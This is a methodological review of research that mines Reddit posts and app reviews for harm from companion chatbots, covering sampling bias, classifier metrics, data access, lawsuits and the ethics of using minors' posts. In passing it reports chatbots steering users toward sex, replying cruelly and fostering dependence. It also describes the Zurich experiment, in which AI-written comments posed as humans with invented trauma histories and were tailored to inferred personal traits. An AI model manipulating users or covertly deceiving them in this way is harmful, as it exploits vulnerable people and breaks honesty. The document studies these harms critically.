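# Mining User Forums and App Reviews for Evidence of Harm from Deployed AI Systems

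## What forums and app reviews can record about harm from AI

People who use AI chatbots write about them on discussion sites such as Reddit and in app store reviews. Some describe harm, such as a habit they cannot break, a chatbot that kept steering the conversation toward sex, or grief after a company changed a product. Since about 2022, researchers have collected these texts in growing numbers to look for post-deployment harm, meaning bad effects on people that occur once an AI system is in public use. They code the texts by assigning defined labels to passages, either by hand or with a language model.

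A typical post runs like this. Someone has exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot and says that staying with a single companion made the attachment stronger. Then the company updates the system, the chatbot behaves differently, and the writer feels manipulated, pushed away and bereaved. The example combines details from several posts that Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, drew from two Reddit communities. A reader could take it as evidence for any of five claims, roughly in order of how hard they are to establish:

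1. Authorship: a person wrote the post.
2. Behaviour: the system did what the post describes.
3. Harm: the author came to harm.
4. Cause: the system brought that harm about.
5. Spread: many other users suffer the same harm.

We can nearly always assume that a person wrote the post, though this is less safe than it once was because social media platforms carry more and more machine-written text. The post is weaker evidence of the chatbot's behaviour than it looks. The company's announcements will confirm that an update took place, but only the author and the company have seen whether the chatbot's replies turned cold. The post also records only perceived harm, meaning harm that the author reports and nobody has measured independently. Someone who writes about grieving is probably grieving, but it is often impossible to tell whether the grief lasted a weekend or led to the writer losing a job.

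Most posts cannot establish what caused the harm. Zhu and colleagues concede that their analysis cannot tell whether the chatbot drove the distress, the person used the chatbot to cope with existing distress, or the chatbot made an existing vulnerability worse. Posts also cannot show how common a harm is, because that requires a count of the users who had no such trouble and wrote nothing. Collecting more posts solves neither problem. Ten thousand people with the same complaint make a hoax or a fluke unlikely, but each of them still offers only a personal theory of the cause.

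The order is not strict. A company that released its logs could quickly establish how its system behaved, and a good survey can measure how many users report distress without establishing the cause.

### Companion chatbots, Reddit and app stores

Much of this research concerns companion chatbots, which are chatbots built or used for an ongoing social relationship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as designed to engage emotionally with users, often by taking on intimate social roles. Two well-known examples are Character.AI and Replika. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, lets each user create a digital companion that adapts to the user's personality. It had more than 10 million users by 2023, according to *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The definition includes "or used" because people also form such relationships with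 general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Using a companion chatbot is not in itself a harm, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies that link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, others that find chatbots reduce loneliness, and others that find no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

Most of the posts come from Reddit, a collection of topic communities called subreddits, each written r/name. Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*), and it counted more than 100,000 active communities that March. Any user can start a subreddit. Members write posts, and others comment on them and vote them up or down. Upvotes earn the author a score called karma and push the post toward the top of the page, so a researcher who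 collects the top posts gets the ones the community liked.

A subreddit's moderators are the users who create and maintain it, and they also write and enforce its rules. These rules are a layer beneath a sitewide policy that Reddit's own staff enforce, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing with the state of California. A moderator who dislikes complaints about a product can therefore remove some of them, and an outsider may never notice.

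Nearly everyone on Reddit writes under a pseudonym, and some open a "throwaway" account for a single sensitive post. Zhu and colleagues think this anonymity makes people more candid about dependency and mental health than they would be in an interview. It also hides age, sex and medical history, and lets one person appear as several.

Forums also lose posts through deletion. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, sampled posts from March 2022 and checked them in August. Users had deleted 48% of their posts on three large advice subreddits, 32.4% on a group of subreddits about mental health, addiction and related subjects, and about 20% on technology subreddits. Most deletions came within the first day or week. Moderators also removed posts, and on r/AmItheAsshole, one of the advice subreddits, the share they removed rose from 14% in 2018 to 78% in 2022.

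For research, why people delete posts matters more than how often they do. Some of the 30 people Reagle interviewed had deleted a post because the problem was solved, others because the replies were hostile or because someone they knew might find it. If chatbot users do the same, the remaining posts underrepresent people who recovered quickly and people whom other members attacked. None of the subreddits in the study was about chatbots, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

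Unlike a forum post, an app review belongs to one product, carries a rating from one to five stars, and is usually short. Its readers are prospective customers and the developer, whereas a post addresses fellow users, who may question the author and draw out details. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, an early study of Replika, began with reviews and describes their limits. The researchers could not learn who the reviewers were or how long they had used the app. Because reviewing is voluntary, reviewers may differ from other users. Some reviews may also be fake, since developers profit from good ones, so even authorship, the easiest of the five claims to establish, is uncertain. The researchers later asked Replika users open-ended questions directly.

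### Four kinds of record

What researchers collect from these places falls into four kinds, and they do not support the same claims.

In first-person accounts, users describe what happened to them. r/ChatbotAddiction consists largely of such accounts, in which people describe compulsive use, withdrawal, relapse and recovery. These accounts are the best source on perceived harm, and often the only source on how it developed over time. However, the writers describe the system's behaviour only from memory and in paraphrase.

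A shared conversation is a screenshot or copied passage of an exchange with the chatbot. Because a researcher can read the system's words, it is much stronger evidence of behaviour than a recollection. Zhang and colleagues assembled 35,390 such excerpts from r/replika, each paired with a post that gives context or a reaction. However, the user chose where each excerpt starts and stops, so a screenshot of a cruel reply may leave out an hour of coaxing that came before it. Users also share what struck them as funny, touching or appalling, so the excerpts do not represent ordinary use of Replika, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that they do.

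An opinion about AI in general may not describe any experience. r/AIDangers is full of posts about extinction, lost jobs and faked video. These posts show what people believe and fear, but they provide almost no evidence for the claims about behaviour, harm and cause. Mixing them with personal accounts distorts the totals. Zhu and colleagues pooled r/AIDangers with r/ChatbotAddiction and found that difficulties with self-regulation, such as addiction and relapse, made up 38.57% of posts, the largest of their five groups. That percentage depends on how many posts came from each subreddit, and it would fall if more came from r/AIDangers, even if people's difficulties stayed the same.

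A star rating with a comment is the least detailed record of a single user's experience, but it firmly ties a complaint to a named product and usually to a date. The evidence has to come from the comment, because one star on its own could mean emotional manipulation or a billing error.

### Harm, risk and the fear of harm

A post about AI can be negative without reporting harm. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, distinguish risk, the probability that a hazard will occur, from harm, a setback to someone's interests, autonomy or lived experience that has already happened. Fear of harm is a further category that is hard to define.

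Some users in Zhu and colleagues' study asked whether embarrassing chats ever disappear, and how long the anxiety lasts after deleting an account. A sensible way to code such posts is to record the anxiety as the harm and the leak as the feared event. This preserves the evidence of real distress without counting a privacy breach that nobody reported. Coders also need to check what caused the distress. Another user in the study was terrified after following expert debate about AI risk and began to panic about dying young, but a chatbot did not cause that suffering.

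Rowe and colleagues keep hypothetical scenarios only if the writer clearly expresses something like anxiety, dread or distress. This rule seems reasonable for a system meant to give early warning, but it means that a count of their posts includes both harms and worries. They call the posts "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of what happens to people.

### Why researchers went to forums

The natural way to look for harm in conversations with AI is to read them, but the companies hold the records. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate came from the company's internal classifiers, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody outside the company has verified it. Zhang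 and colleagues used screenshots because private chat data is scarce and earlier work had relied on surveys and interviews.

The other reason is that some harm develops over time. Many safety studies give a chatbot a single alarming prompt and grade the reply, which does not reveal dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) explains that attachment grows through repeated exchanges, and a system that remembers what the user told it creates something like a shared history. The damage may appear months later as lost sleep, neglected schoolwork or friends who have stopped calling. Even a complete chat log won't record this damage unless the user mentions it, nor will it record harm to people who never used the product.

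Lawsuits and press reports cover long stretches of time, but Diel and colleagues say they are not representative and do not prove cause. Forum posts have the same weaknesses, but there are far more of them, and some describe trouble that would never reach a court or a newspaper.

The earliest work on Replika mostly found benefits; the study that began with app reviews identified four types of social support. A line of research centred on harm began with *Too human and not human enough* (2022), for which Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues coded 582 posts by hand. Zhang and colleagues followed in 2025 with a study of thousands of screenshots. The collections grew quickly in 2026. In April, *Frictionless Love* extracted 8,207 accounts of interaction with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven communities. In September, Namvarpour and colleagues screened 895,600 posts from 260 communities and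 ended with usable quotations from 3,930 posts. By October, Rowe and colleagues had used a model to narrow 5.7 million posts to 575,000.

### Measuring how well a study sorts its posts

No team reads millions of posts, so a language model does most of the sorting, and its mistakes become the study's mistakes. Four measures describe how good the sorting is and what it found. Suppose that a model looks for posts reporting emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for comfort that the user struggles to reduce or that damages other parts of life. A careful human reader then labels the same 100 posts:

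| | Reader: dependence | Reader: no dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Recall is the share of posts in the category that the model flagged, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Raising one tends to lower the other. A model that flagged every post in this sample would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25.

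Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders beyond chance. The coders are usually people, but here the model can be one of them. The model and the reader agree on 85 of the 100 posts. The model flags 20% of posts and the reader 25%, so if both had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65 of the sample. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

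Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has some property. In the table it is 25% of these 100 posts, which does not show what share of chatbot users are dependent. Published figures also depend on the population measured. Zhang and colleagues identified harmful chatbot behaviour in 29.3% of excerpts that users chose to post, while OpenAI's estimate of severe distress was 0.15% of everyone using ChatGPT. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different properties in different populations.

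Real scores look much like the invented ones. Namvarpour and colleagues used a model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of parents or exams. On 1,000 test posts, it reached a precision of 0.954, a recall of 0.740 and a kappa of 0.771. About one in twenty of the posts it selected was wrong, and it missed roughly a quarter of those it should have found, even though the screening as a whole was meant to favour recall. These scores measure how well the model classified the text of the posts. Nobody checked any author's age, so Namvarpour and colleagues call the posts "teen relevant" and don't claim that any particular writer was a teenager.

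## Choosing communities and collecting posts

Before a model sorts any posts, researchers choose the communities, dates and search terms, and discard posts that are too short or have lost their text. Four studies show how much these choices matter. *Frictionless Love*, from Nokia Bell Labs, examined the roles companion chatbots play for their users. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for harm from any kind of AI. The other two studies come from one group at Drexel University. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) covered only posts on r/CharacterAI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The group's later study, by Namvarpour and colleagues, covered 260 subreddits.

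| Study | Source of posts | Starting collection | Cuts along the way | Final collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (r/CharacterAI) | PullPush | 6,133 keyword hits | 5,535 after removing duplicates and deleted posts; 497 that a model attributed to teenagers | 318 posts, after a check by hand |
| Namvarpour and colleagues (260 subreddits) | Arctic Shift | 895,600 posts | 9,884 with a high enough keyword score; 6,511 that a model judged teen relevant; 5,608 after removing duplicate, deleted and very short posts | 3,930 posts with a usable quotation |
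| *Frictionless Love* | Arctic Shift | 70 candidate subreddits | 7 subreddits, with 248,830 posts | 8,207 interactions |
| Rowe and colleagues | Web crawl that follows Reddit's rules | 5.7 million posts in 1,000 subreddits | Posts of fewer than 50 words dropped, then a model's harm filter | 575,000 posts about harm from AI |

The r/CharacterAI paper reports that 746 posts were removed at the first cut, but this number is probably a slip. The paper lists 428 duplicates and 170 removed or deleted posts, which add up to 598, exactly the difference between 6,133 and 5,535.

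### The question and the communities

The right way to collect posts depends on the research question. A team that wants to know how users describe their dependence on an AI system can search for posts that mention it. To measure how much of a community's conversation concerns dependence, the team needs a sample of posts chosen without regard to topic. A keyword search would overstate that share because it selects posts that mention dependence.

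The Nokia team searched Reddit for "AI companion", "AI boyfriend", "AI girlfriend", "chatbot relationship" and "virtual partner". From the 70 subreddits this produced, it kept the seven that were about social companions, had at least 6,000 members, and consisted of people describing their own daily use. Most of the search phrases suggest romance, so the search favored romantic communities in a study about the roles chatbots play. r/replika supplied 62% of the posts and r/CharacterAI another 28%, while r/therapyGPT supplied only 639 posts. Percentages pooled across all seven therefore probably describe Replika more than companion chatbots in general.

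Namvarpour and colleagues searched more widely, using a tool that also looked for communities about roleplay and general-purpose chatbots. They kept any community with substantial discussion of people's experiences with generative AI. This makes the results less dependent on the fans of one product, but it also brings in hundreds of thousands of posts that have nothing to do with relationships, so the later filters have to remove more.

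Rowe and colleagues ran a harm filter over a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of hits, and then collected posts from those subreddits back to January 2025. About one in ten of the collected posts concerns harm from AI. The share across Reddit is surely much lower, because they chose subreddits where such posts were most common.

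The same choice can distort trends. The collection includes subreddits where complaints surged in May 2026 but omits those that were full of complaints in early 2025 and had gone quiet by May 2026. Complaints will then seem to rise toward the end of the period even if they stayed flat across Reddit. Rowe and colleagues report steady growth in several kinds of complaint, including grief over discontinued companions, and some of that growth could come from how they selected subreddits. Choosing the subreddits from a sample covering all 18 months would have avoided most of the problem.

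Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026), whose approach Rowe and colleagues adapted, used a more lenient rule in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*. They took 100 posts from each of 117,390 subreddits and kept every subreddit with at least one relevant post, which left 6,774. Even this rule favours communities devoted to the topic. If one post in 500 is relevant, a sample of 100 will contain no relevant posts about 82% of the time, so the rule can exclude a large general subreddit that has thousands of them.

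### Dates

The date range of a collection determines which version of a product the posts describe. The r/CharacterAI posts date from January 2023 to 8 April 2025, a period when Character.AI accepted users as young as 13. In November 2025 the company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s, so the posts describe a service that teenagers can no longer use in the same way.

*Frictionless Love* covers each subreddit from its start to October 2025. The collection begins in March 2017 for r/replika and in January 2009, long before ChatGPT, for r/Chatbots. Posts from 2017 and 2025 may both describe "my Replika", but the software changed a great deal between those years. Long collections are useful for tracking change if the study reports results by year.

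### Search terms that find what they name

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues searched r/CharacterAI for addict\*, dependant, dependent, obsess\*, attach\* and rely\*, where the asterisk stands for any ending. They checked that the hits were relevant, then added recurring terms, including "quit", "craving", "unhealthy" and "I can't live without". They then coded the posts against a standard model of behavioural addiction whose six components include withdrawal and relapse.

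The posts matched the model of addiction almost inevitably, because a search for "quit" and "craving" selects accounts of withdrawal and relapse. The same search on a forum for crossword fans would also find people who call themselves addicts.

This matters little for the study's own purpose, which was to learn how teenagers who feel hooked describe the experience and why some of them stop. The team says it did not try to capture every relevant post. But the 318 posts cannot show what share of teenage users are dependent, or even whether dependence is a common topic on r/CharacterAI.

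Keyword searches also miss relevant posts. Taken literally, rely\* matches "relying" but not "relied" or "reliance". A teenager who writes about talking to a character until four in the morning and then failing a maths test may use none of the listed words. The collection therefore leans toward people who already think of their habit as an addiction, and they may differ from people with the same habit who don't see it that way.

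For the 260 subreddits, Namvarpour and colleagues scored posts instead of using a simple list of terms. Posts earned points for terms from 11 groups and extra points for certain combinations, such as attachment with distress. The score is less crude than a list, but it still favors posts about dependence. The prompt later used to extract quotations from the posts also prioritized dependence, difficulty stopping and loneliness. These two steps partly explain why dependence is prominent among the study's 53 topics.

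A team can check what its search missed by reading a random sample of the posts it rejected. The scoring step rejected 885,716 posts. If just one in 200 of those belonged in the study, the search missed about 4,400 posts, more than the 3,930 in the final collection. Ruling out a rate that low requires a large sample. Someone who finds nothing relevant in 600 rejected posts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 200. Thomas and colleagues considered such a check infeasible at their scale and instead used a set of posts they had labelled by hand to estimate how many they had missed.

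### Popularity thresholds

r/CharacterAI was much bigger than most of the other communities in *Frictionless Love*, so the Nokia team thinned it out. It set a threshold of 25 on each post's popularity score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, and sampled 70,445 posts above it. The other six subreddits contributed all their posts.

Collecting only posts above a score threshold favours what the community liked, and on a fan forum jokes and shared grievances tend to do well. A frightened post from a new account may get two upvotes and one kind reply, and a complaint that divides readers can end up near zero because the downvotes cancel the upvotes. Researchers cannot tell from the remaining posts how many distressed posts the threshold removed.

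The score threshold also makes comparisons between communities unreliable. The average score was 2.58 on r/Chatbots and 3.99 on r/AIRelationships, so the same threshold would have removed most of their posts. If r/CharacterAI looks more cheerful or angrier than r/AIRelationships, the threshold may be the cause. A random sample of the same size, drawn month by month, would have solved the size problem without selecting for popularity.

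Scores also keep changing after a post appears. The Arctic Shift archive updates its records after 36 hours so that scores can settle, according to Context7's copy of its documentation, *Arctic Shift*. A team that retrieves scores from Reddit a year later may get different scores, and therefore a different set of posts scoring above 25.

### Length limits, comments and duplicates

Rowe and colleagues dropped posts of fewer than 50 words. Thomas and colleagues required at least 100 characters, which excluded 23% of Reddit posts. These limits are reasonable because short posts are hard to interpret, but both would exclude a post that reads only "They deleted her and I can't stop crying".

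Both teams also left out all comments because their crawl captured only some of them. In comments, other users say that the same thing happened to them or ask whether the poster changed a setting, and the poster may later report that everything is fine.

Some exclusions that suit one research question remove evidence needed for another. Namvarpour and colleagues told their model to skip copied chatbot text unless the user added relevant experience. That makes sense in a study of what users feel, but it discards some of the best evidence of how the chatbot behaved.

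People paste the same post into several subreddits, and these duplicates can make one story look like a pattern. Authors who post often can also skew the results, though less severely. The r/CharacterAI study checked for this and found that its 318 posts came from 291 accounts, 268 of which had contributed a single post. The 260-subreddit study analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,523 authors, nearly five each, so the percentage of quotations on a topic can differ from the percentage of authors who raised it.

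### Getting the posts

Reddit posts used to be easy to get because Pushshift, an independent archive, copied them soon after they appeared and shared them for free. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for its official interface, through which programs request data. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would still get free access. Reddit cut off Pushshift on 2 May and restricted its use to moderators in June, according to a timeline by Xpoz (2026), a company that sells access to social media data.

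Of the three main ways researchers now get posts, the official interface is the safest legally. Reddit grants access case by case, and since November 2025 newcomers have had to apply, stating their purpose, the subreddits they want and the number of requests they expect to make, according to the company blog Molehill. However, the interface gives poor access to older posts. In a test on 18 current affairs subreddits in June 2023, *PETLP* (2025) found few posts older than about six months. A team that starts today can collect new posts as they appear, but it may be unable to get posts from the month before a product update.

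Independent archives fill that gap. PullPush inherited Pushshift's data and offers keyword search without registration. Arctic Shift offers both search and bulk downloads. To check Arctic Shift, the Nokia team fetched 1,000 recent posts per community through the official interface and found every one in the archive with matching details. This suggests that its coverage of recent posts is good, but the check did not include older posts, such as those in r/replika from 2017.

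The third way to collect posts is a web crawl that obeys Reddit's rules, including its robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, had such a crawl with more than two billion posts. Few universities could build one, and the team could not share the posts or the crawler.

A popular shortcut for collecting Reddit posts has been to add ".json" to a page's address, which returns the page as structured data without a login. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) tried four ways of getting posts from Twitter/X, all of which failed, and settled on Reddit after this shortcut worked and returned relevant posts. The review is dated July 2026, but according to Tech for Dev, Reddit had already announced on 28 May that it would shut the shortcut down. The episode also suggests that so much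 of this research concerns Reddit because researchers could get its posts, whether or not its users are the right people to study.

Reddit is building a programme for academics, Reddit for Researchers, with OpenMined. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports "dozens of researchers" in the trial and plans for an outside board to approve requests. However, a scholar's conference notes on snurb.info say the programme has failed to materialise. Neither page is dated, so the notes may be older, but even a working trial with dozens of places would leave out most of the field.

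### Reddit's terms and lawsuits

Reddit's terms restrict how people collect posts and whether they may pass them on. Two lawsuits, both against companies, are testing how far Reddit can enforce its control over collection. Neither had reached a decision on the merits by late 2026.

In the first, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, accusing it of scraping posts to train its chatbot, Claude. The five claims, all under state law, include breach of contract and trespass on Reddit's servers. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. Her order decides only which court hears the case. Parts of it, including a statement that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, read as if Reddit had already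 won, but the order relies on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer.

Reddit filed the second suit in October 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that provide scraping or proxy services. It alleges that they got around technical barriers, partly by taking its posts from Google's search results. Around the end of July 2026, a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, allowed the claims under US anti-circumvention law to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that he dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because federal copyright law overrides them. Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about the same two kinds of claim in Reddit's California case, though the facts alleged there were different.

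For a university team, the California case probably matters more. Researchers who copy text often rely on fair use, but Rijo points out that fair use is a defence to copyright claims, not to claims for breach of contract. The New York case may matter more for the archives. If Reddit wins, the people who run PullPush and Arctic Shift could decide that continuing is too risky, and studies that depend on those archives would lose their source as abruptly as Pushshift's users did.

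### Deleted posts and replication

An archive that copies posts soon after they appear usually keeps the text even if the author later deletes it. It misses posts deleted before it copies them, and it may miss later edits, as *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) notes about Pushshift.

Only 170 of the 6,133 hits in the r/CharacterAI study, under 3%, were marked "removed" or "deleted", whereas Reagle found that authors had deleted between a fifth and a half of posts on other subreddits. The difference is probably because PullPush returns posts that have since disappeared from Reddit, according to Archivarix's *PullPush.io*. The mark may appear mainly on posts whose text was gone before the archive copied them. If so, the 318 posts probably include some that their authors have since taken down.

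The crawl that Rowe and colleagues used removes deleted posts, whereas the archive keeps them. Two teams could therefore study the same subreddit over the same months and get different results without either making a mistake. For example, if people who recover tend to delete their posts, the archive will show more recoveries than the crawl.

A user who wants a post removed everywhere has to make several requests. Arctic Shift takes removal requests through a form, and Heitmann's *Arctic Shift* links to separate forms for Pushshift and PullPush. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, also hosts a copy of the Arctic Shift archive that runs to February 2026. Pushshift had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* lists this among the purported reasons Reddit cut it off. The cut-off also ended Reagle's measurements of deletion.

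A researcher who suspects moderators of suppressing complaints about a chatbot needs to know which posts they removed. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020) identified removed posts by comparing a copy made within seconds of posting with another made about two months later. Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, argue that the loss of archives now forces researchers to record posts as they appear. They released a tool that does this through the official interface, but it cannot recover anything from before a team switches it on.

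Thomas and colleagues may not republish posts, so they share links and labels, and other researchers must download the text again. This respects deletions, but the collection shrinks every month, and the losses aren't random. The team also dropped 1,349 of the 6,774 relevant subreddits because they had been made private, quarantined or banned by 7 January 2026. Rowe and colleagues instead released summaries of posts, which remain available after the posts are deleted, but nobody outside their team can check them against the originals.

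### What a study must report

An exact copy of the collection is therefore often out of reach. Another team can still repeat the procedure if the study reports:

- the archive, interface or crawl it used, and the date of the download as well as the dates of the posts
- every subreddit with its number of posts, and the rule that excluded the other candidates
- the exact search terms, including wildcards, and whether the search covered titles, main text or comments
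- any minimum length or popularity score, and when the source recorded the score
- the number of posts left after each cut, with duplicates, deletions and irrelevant posts counted separately
- the number of authors behind the final posts
- whether the collection keeps posts that their authors deleted after the source copied them
- the links or identifiers of the final posts with their labels, where Reddit's terms and the ethics board allow it

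## Ethics of using public posts, especially those by minors

Most people whose posts appear in these studies never learn about the research. Ethics boards usually allow this, largely on the basis of legal definitions. Those definitions do not settle whether the users would object or what researchers owe them, particularly when the users are children.

### What ethics boards decide

Under US federal rules, a living person becomes a human subject if a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or obtains private information that identifies them. Downloading old posts involves no interaction, and a post that anyone can read is hard to call private. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder describe managing their time, follows this reasoning and adds that the researchers collected no usernames or posting histories. The Drexel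 group's ethics board ruled that neither the 260-subreddit study nor the r/CharacterAI study, which first appeared as *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), involved human subjects.

Some ethics boards review studies of public posts rather than ruling that they don't involve human subjects. Lancaster University's committee reviewed and approved *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), which profiled people who say they have bipolar disorder, and Zhang and colleagues had approval for their study of Replika screenshots. Some US boards instead exempt a study, meaning that it involves human subjects but carries too little risk to need a full review.

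Whether a study counts as human-subjects research matters more for children than for adults. Federal rules give children extra protection in such research, usually including a requirement for a parent's permission. If a review board decides that a study of teenagers' posts does not involve human subjects, that protection does not apply, and the board can decide this without considering the risk to the teenagers.

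Some researchers treat an ethics board's ruling as a minimum. He et al. (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, qualified for an exemption but still asked their ethics committee for informal advice, because they thought the board's rules might not be enough to protect a community. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that posting in public is not consent to research.

### What users expect

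In the best-known study of users' views, *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought that researchers should need consent. But their answers varied with the research topic, who was doing the research and how the results would appear. For example, a user might accept having their tweets about football counted but object to having a tweet about self-harm quoted in a publication.

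It is unclear how far this applies to Reddit, where people use pseudonyms. They may worry less because nobody knows who they are, or more because they chose a pseudonym to say something secret. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) states that Reddit users are typically unaware of research on their posts. Reddit's privacy policy allowed outsiders to copy posts when *Understanding who uses Reddit* appeared, but that paper also says users probably do not know this.

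The main professional guidance is *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020), which franzke, Bechmann and colleagues wrote for the Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society. Researchers are supposed to reconsider the ethics at each stage of a project and to protect people more carefully the more vulnerable they are; the guidelines don't list permitted methods. They suggest that researchers can wait until publication to seek consent, and then ask only the people whose words will appear. That is feasible for a paper with 40 quotations, even if nobody could ask everyone who wrote 575,000 posts. With minors, however, it means that an adult stranger sends a child a private message about a post that may be embarrassing.

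Researchers can also ask the community. *Community Archetypes* (2023) urges researchers to work with moderators and users, and to make sure the community both allows and wants the research. Moderators know which members are vulnerable and which topics attract harassment. But they cannot consent on anyone else's behalf, and the moderators of a product's fan forum have a reason to refuse a study of its harms.

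*Understanding who uses Reddit* reports that guidelines and comparable projects accept research without consent if it protects users' anonymity. The ethics of such research therefore depend largely on whether users stay anonymous, which has become harder to promise.

### Observing and intervening

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a subreddit where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments from accounts that passed as human. Some comments included an invented personal history, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could appeal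 to that person. The subreddit's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators told the subreddit's users in April 2025.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The team's instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had consented. After the disclosure, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult communities before future experiments.

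The researchers had a serious argument for deceiving some people under strict conditions. People react differently when they know they are debating a machine, and other groups can run the same kind of campaign with worse motives and no ethics committee. But this argument does not justify telling strangers about a rape that never happened, in a forum where real survivors might reply.

Unlike the Zurich study, studies that mine old posts don't affect the conversations they examine. The Drexel group read r/CharacterAI posts after they were written, so any harm to the people who posted comes from what the researchers store, share or publish. That difference justifies lighter review. But like the Zurich researchers, the Drexel group had a model guess a personal trait, in this case age, from what people had written.

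The experiment also affects anyone who mines posts for testimony, because a later study using archived r/changemyview posts could count the invented survivor as a real one.

### Whether to include minors

The first argument for excluding minors' posts is lack of consent. A 14-year-old cannot normally agree to take part in research without a parent, and neither the child nor the parent has agreed to this use. The posts are also unusually sensitive. Namvarpour and colleagues list emotional dependence, mental health, sexuality, self-harm and suicide among the subjects in their collection. A teenager who writes about sexual roleplay with a chatbot could still be traced at 25, when they may be applying for jobs and have long forgotten the account, and deleting the post may not remove every copy.

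Asking for parents' permission could do more harm than going without it. A researcher would have to identify the child and then reveal the post to a parent, who may be the person the child most wants to hide it from. Some of the r/CharacterAI posts describe absent or hostile parents. US rules let a review board waive parental permission where it would not reasonably protect the child, such as in cases of abuse or neglect. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) argues that getting consent was impracticable for its own study and would have meant contacting minors.

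The main argument for including minors' posts is that leaving them out hides harm to the group people worry about most. Adults' accounts are a poor substitute. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions from two subreddits for teenagers with 139 from six subreddits for parents. Parents raised sexual content as a risk in 47% of their posts, compared with 6% for teenagers. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, compared with 5% for parents. A regulator who heard only from parents would conclude that the main risk was sexual content and might never learn that teenagers find emotional support in these systems.

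Excluding minors is also hard because Reddit does not show users' ages. A team that wants only adults has to guess every author's age, the same intrusive step that including minors requires, and some teenagers will still be included. Many studies include minors without saying so. *Frictionless Love*, for example, drew heavily on r/CharacterAI, so it almost certainly contains posts by children.

On balance, the case for including minors is stronger than the case for excluding them, provided that researchers protect them better than they protect adults. Of the ways research can intrude on minors, quoting their posts adds the least to the evidence. Counting the teenage posts that mention lost sleep, for example, provides most of the evidence, and researchers can show readers what such a post is like by inventing an example and labeling it as invented.

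### Data protection law

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. It has little relevance to this research because it generally does not apply to a university that copies posts from an archive, and it does not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17.

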